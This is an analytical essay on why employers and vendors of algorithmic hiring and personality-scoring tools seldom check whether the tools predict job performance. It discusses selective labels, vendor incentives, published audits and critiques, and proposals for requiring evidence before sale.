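An employer who buys a scoring tool soon knows what it costs and how much time it saves. The employer will find it much harder to tell whether the tool picks better people, and neither the employer nor the vendor gains much from finding out.

### The employer sees only the people it hires

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 60 of them would do well. The employer buys a tool that, unknown to anyone, picks at random. On average, this is what happens:

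| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 12 | 8 |
| Rejected | 48 | 32 |

The employer sees only the top row, where 12 of 20 hires succeeded. That looks respectable, and the managers who work with those 12 may well credit the tool. The rejected applicants would have succeeded at the same 60% rate, but nobody finds out because they work elsewhere. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

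A tool that works is almost as hard to recognise as one that doesn't. If scores correlated with performance at 0.24, the average in HireVue's published study, 14 or 15 of the 20 hires would do well. Random picks would produce 14 or more good hires over a fifth of the time. An employer would need about 130 people hired without looking at their scores to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. If it hired only the top fifth of scorers, the narrower range of scores would reduce the correlation among them to about 0.11, and the employer would need nearly 600 hires, which would take about 30 years at 20 hires a year.

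*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that a vendor that builds a test from a client's staff records also can't learn how the applicants the client rejected would have performed. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at the lender Upstart, which sees defaults only among people who got a loan.

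An employer can test a tool by comparing the success rate of its hires before and after adopting it, scoring applicants for a year without showing anyone the scores, or deliberately hiring a few low scorers. All three methods require the employer to track how its hires turn out.

### Few employers check

Most employers don't check whether their hiring methods produce good employees. The American human-resources association SHRM surveyed its members for *2026 Recruiting Executives Benchmarking* and found that only 20% of organisations measured the quality of their hires, the same share as a year earlier. According to Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Doing a Lousy Job in How They Hire* (2019), the management professor Peter Cappelli estimated that year that about a third of US companies monitored whether their hiring practices led to good employees. The questions differed, so the two figures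 don't show a decline.

In a smaller survey, published in Testlify's *The Skills-First Talent Report 2026* (2026), 44.5% of about 130 human-resources and talent leaders said nobody formally validated their assessments, and another 6.3% said their organisation relied on vendors' claims. Testlify sells assessments, so it has an interest in the subject. A third of respondents said they used no skills assessments, so some of those who reported no validation may have had nothing to validate.

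These results reflect just as badly on traditional hiring. Only 8.4% of Testlify's respondents were very confident that their process picked the best candidate rather than the best interviewer, and 45.8% said it depended on the manager or the role. An employer that has never checked whether its own interviews work is unlikely to demand better evidence from a vendor.

### Who gains and who pays

The employer notices faster hiring within weeks. SHRM found that the median time to fill an ordinary job fell from 44 days to 39 in a year, while the median recruiter at the largest organisations went from handling 60 vacancies to 100. SHRM suggests AI may have helped speed up hiring but didn't test this. A recruiter with 100 vacancies is likely to welcome a tool that shortens the list of applicants, whether or not it finds the right people.

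A Clearspeed sales page gives five headline figures, none of which is an accuracy rate. One is a 200% rise in fraud findings at Allianz, and another is a 65% fall in fraud findings at US Special Operations Command. Both could be real benefits, since a test may catch some people and deter others. But when a rise and a fall are both presented as successes, a buyer can hardly tell what failure would look like.

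A tool also gives the employer a procedure to cite when defending a decision. Wang and colleagues argue that software lets companies reject people "with an air of impartiality". That is a plausible motive for buying a tool, but nobody seems to have measured such motives.

The employer who buys a tool bears only part of the harm from its mistakes. With 20 jobs and 60 good applicants, even a perfect tool would have to turn away 40 good applicants, and the random tool turned away 48. Compared with a perfect tool, the random one left the employer with eight bad hires and eight more good applicants without a job. The employer will notice the bad hires and can train or replace them. The applicants will probably never know, because, as Rhea and colleagues wrote in 2022, job seekers rarely have a choice about automated screening and usually aren't told about it. Some places now require notice, but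 applicants can't learn from a notice that their score was wrong.

A rejected applicant can try another employer, and Wang and colleagues accept this as a reason to judge hiring tools less strictly than tools used in court. This protection depends on employers making different mistakes. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly screens out a good applicant 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten screen the applicant out is about 1 in 170,000. If all ten use the same tool and it gives the applicant the same score each time, the chance is 30%. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that shared software can make employers' hiring worse overall even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. There doesn't seem to be public data on how many employers in one job market share a tool.

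### Why a vendor may prefer not to know

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for quality, so sellers have less reason to provide it. A vendor that spends two years on a validation study competes with vendors that write "scientifically validated" on their websites without having done one.

Such a study also needs data that the vendor may not have. Raghavan and colleagues note that many companies don't keep good records of how their employees perform. Of the 18 vendors they examined, 14 had 50 or fewer employees.

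A validation study could also hurt the vendor. A study large enough to show that scores predict performance may also show that they predict it badly for older applicants, or that one ethnic group scores much lower. The vendor then has to explain these differences to its customers, and rejected applicants' lawyers can ask for the study. No one appears to have measured how often vendors avoid research for this reason.

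Discrimination law adds to the incentive to sell tools before validating them. American employers generally have to justify a test only if it has an adverse impact. Raghavan and colleagues found that several vendors therefore test a model for gaps in pass rates between groups, remove the features responsible and test again. If the pass rates end up close enough, the law may never require the employer to show that the test works.

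### What vendors disclose

To find out what vendors made public, Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 recruiting companies, mostly well-funded start-ups. They kept the 18 that had an English-language website and clearly sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants. In April 2019 they read every page of those vendors' websites, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars.

| Evidence of validation on the website | Vendors |
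|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| A claim of validation without details | 2 |
| Some description, or a small case study | 2 |
| Several studies | 1 |

By contrast, 15 of the 18 vendors mentioned bias. Good&Co, the one vendor with several studies, had validated its personality questionnaire but published no similar validation for the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit".

A vendor with no validation evidence on its website may still show studies to customers in private. The sample was drawn from a list of start-ups, so it probably also left out older test publishers, which have a longer tradition of publishing technical manuals. Vendors can also publish evidence later. HireVue was among the 13 with nothing on validation, and five years later its researchers published the peer-reviewed study of job performance.

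Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. In a larger review, Roemmich and colleagues examined what emotion-reading services promise employers and found that the services presented using their technology as a moral duty.

### Does the product work at all?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI make the same mistake as its buyers when they debate whether a tool is fair, explainable or open to misuse, because they usually assume it does what the vendor says. Audits of hiring tools, for example, check whether pass rates meet the four-fifths rule but rarely mention validation, even though a tool that doesn't work has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

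"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some products are built for impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have design or programming faults, fail under real conditions, or come with false claims about what they can do.

A buyer that can't check a tool may still act on its results. In 2014 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English exams in Britain in place of visa applicants. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results but began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classified as invalid, ETS made between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations.

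A collection of reported failures can't show how common failure is, because journalists seldom write about software that works. Many of the tools described here also can't be sorted simply into those that work and those that don't. A correlation of 0.24 offers a real but small benefit, which a buyer still has to weigh against the costs. But Raji and colleagues are right that whether a tool works should be asked before whether it is fair, because a random score isn't worth using even if it gives men and women equally high scores.

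### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues go further and object to a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide something about that person on the strength of the prediction. They found 47 examples and studied eight, including HireVue. They raise seven objections, which apply to hiring like this:

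| Objection | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | The people who sell most may drive their colleagues away |
| The outcome is a stand-in for the real goal | Client ratings replace the quality of a tutor's teaching |
| The training data come from different people | The model learns only from those the employer hired |
| Nobody can predict the outcome well | Much of a career depends on later events |
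| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If success rates differ, a well-calibrated score can't give both groups the same rate of false alarms |
| Fair appeals are expensive | Reviewing rejections uses up the time saved |
| People adapt to the test | Applicants add keywords and fancy words |

Fixing any one of these problems tends to remove what made the system attractive. An employer could run experiments, collect better data and hear appeals, but the tool would no longer be quick and cheap. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, rather than leaving outsiders to prove harm. In 2023 they called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 version, they say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

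The argument in "Against Predictive Optimization" doesn't cover every product. Under the paper's definition, software that imitates human raters automates judgment rather than predicting an outcome. HireVue's current interview scores fit that description, and most inferred personality scores are estimates of questionnaire results. Such tools avoid some of the paper's seven objections, but they reproduce the errors of the raters or questionnaires they imitate.

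A broader reply is that most of the seven objections apply to people too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, later criticised predictive AI in the book *AI Snake Oil*. The psychologist Inzlicht answered in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that software should be judged against current practice rather than perfection. Interviewers also use stand-ins for performance, and applicants game them. Inzlicht mentions a friend with perfect eyesight who wore glasses to an interview to look smarter. Researchers can also test an algorithm for bias and correct it, which is much harder with an interviewer.

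The evidence that formulas match or beat human judgment is strong. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, summarises two large reviews:

| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

A formula for predicting reoffending can be very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave parole applicants in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

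Recht thinks formulas beat experts almost automatically because of how researchers set up the comparison. Researchers give the formula and the expert the same data and a short list of possible outcomes, then score both on average accuracy. If the future resembles the past, a rule that fits past outcomes is very hard to beat. An expert may spot an exceptional case, but such cases have little effect on the average.

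That explanation also limits how far the evidence supports vendors' tools. Burgess had a record of what happened to the men, and a vendor without outcome data lacks the advantage that makes formulas outperform human judgment. The reviews support using rules that somebody has checked against results, so they are no evidence for an unchecked personality score, even if a computer produces it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that mixing human and machine decisions can shift attention to whatever the machine handles and away from the moral questions.

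Wang and colleagues also suggest choosing at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. Inzlicht replies that setting a standard already involves prediction, and that random choice wastes whatever else is known about people. In the example with 20 jobs, replacing a tool with a correlation of 0.24 with a lottery would leave the employer with two or three fewer good hires. If the tool had no validity, the employer would lose nothing by switching, and the applicants who lost would at least have a fresh chance at the next employer.

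### When a recruiter asks a chatbot

General language models make these incentives worse in one respect. A recruiter can paste a résumé into a chatbot and ask how conscientious the applicant is. The chatbot's developer hasn't sold a personality test or advertised its accuracy, so there may be no claim to investigate and no validation study to request. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited classifying people by their personal traits. The recruiter's wording is part of the test, so a colleague who words the question differently is using a different test. The applicant can't find out about the answer unless somebody saves it.

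How often people ask AI tools for a personality score is unknown. SHRM reports that human-resources staff use AI more for recruiting than for anything else, but that includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews. In a 2025 poll of more than 1,300 American managers by the careers site Resume Builder, about six in ten said they used AI, most often ChatGPT, in decisions about their direct reports. Neither source counts requests for a personality score.

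Anyone can test a public chatbot, which is one advantage it has over proprietary software. Härtel needed no permission to compare Copilot's scores with real test results. An employer could read that study before trying the same thing, though a different model or prompt might do better or worse.

### Should vendors have to prove it first?

Medical device regulation is one model for requiring evidence before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk. Companies can sell most low-risk devices, such as bandages, without a review. For most medium-risk devices, the maker has to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, which often doesn't take a clinical trial. Only the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full clinical evidence.

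Companies can still sell some products without regulatory review. In 2017 the health software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, apparently without FDA clearance. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic said the tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it in 76% to 83% of pairs. Hundreds of hospitals used it before an outside study in 2021 found the figure was 63%, and Epic later stopped selling that version. A company that sells a voice-based stress test for general wellness may also avoid the rules for medical devices.

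A comparable rule for character scores might bar vendors from selling a score for decisions on jobs, insurance or public benefits until they had published a study testing it on people whose data was not used to build the model. The study would report how stable the scores are, how well they predict the relevant outcome and how the results differ between groups. This would deal with most of the incentives above. Honest vendors would no longer be at a disadvantage, because every vendor would have to pay for a study, and no vendor could avoid finding out about an adverse impact.

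The rule would have real costs:

- **Money.** In fiscal 2025 the FDA's standard fees were about $24,000 for a medium-risk device and $540,000 for a full approval, on top of the research itself. Large vendors could absorb such costs more easily than a company with 50 employees.
- **Time.** Job performance takes months to measure, and a vendor can't collect results until somebody uses the tool. A trial in which employers record the scores but don't see them would solve this, at the price of delay.
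- **Updates.** Some vendors change their software every month, and an old study may not describe the new version. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get planned changes approved in advance, which could work here too.
- **False confidence.** If a new product only had to match an existing one, a weak personality score could become the standard for the next, and both would carry an official approval.

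The rule could also backfire by covering only software. Employers could still use casual interviews, which probably predict performance less well than the best published tool. Because nobody sells a chatbot as a personality test, a rule about sales also wouldn't stop recruiters from using one that way. To prevent that, the rule would have to place the duty on the employer that uses the score.

These costs are easier to justify when a wrong score can deprive someone of a job, an insurance payment or a visa, but they would be excessive for a sales pitch. Wang and colleagues likewise want stricter scrutiny where the consequences are severe or people have little choice. A babysitter rating like Predictim's would probably never pass, since no start-up could afford a study large enough to test it. Parents would lose a product that might conceivably have helped, but sitters would no longer lose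 work because of an untested rating.

Less demanding proposals rely on companies to ask better questions. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that developers write down, before building a tool, whether the task and the data are suitable. This takes little effort, but a developer who wants to sell the product can judge both too favorably. Raji and colleagues suggest that buyers make performance a condition of purchase, which needs no new law. An insurer or government agency could refuse to pay until the vendor had correctly predicted outcomes it had never seen. So far, buyers seem to want less than that. When Testlify asked respondents what validation they expected from a provider, 41.9% chose evidence of reliability and consistency, which a useless test can also have. None chose a published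 technical manual.
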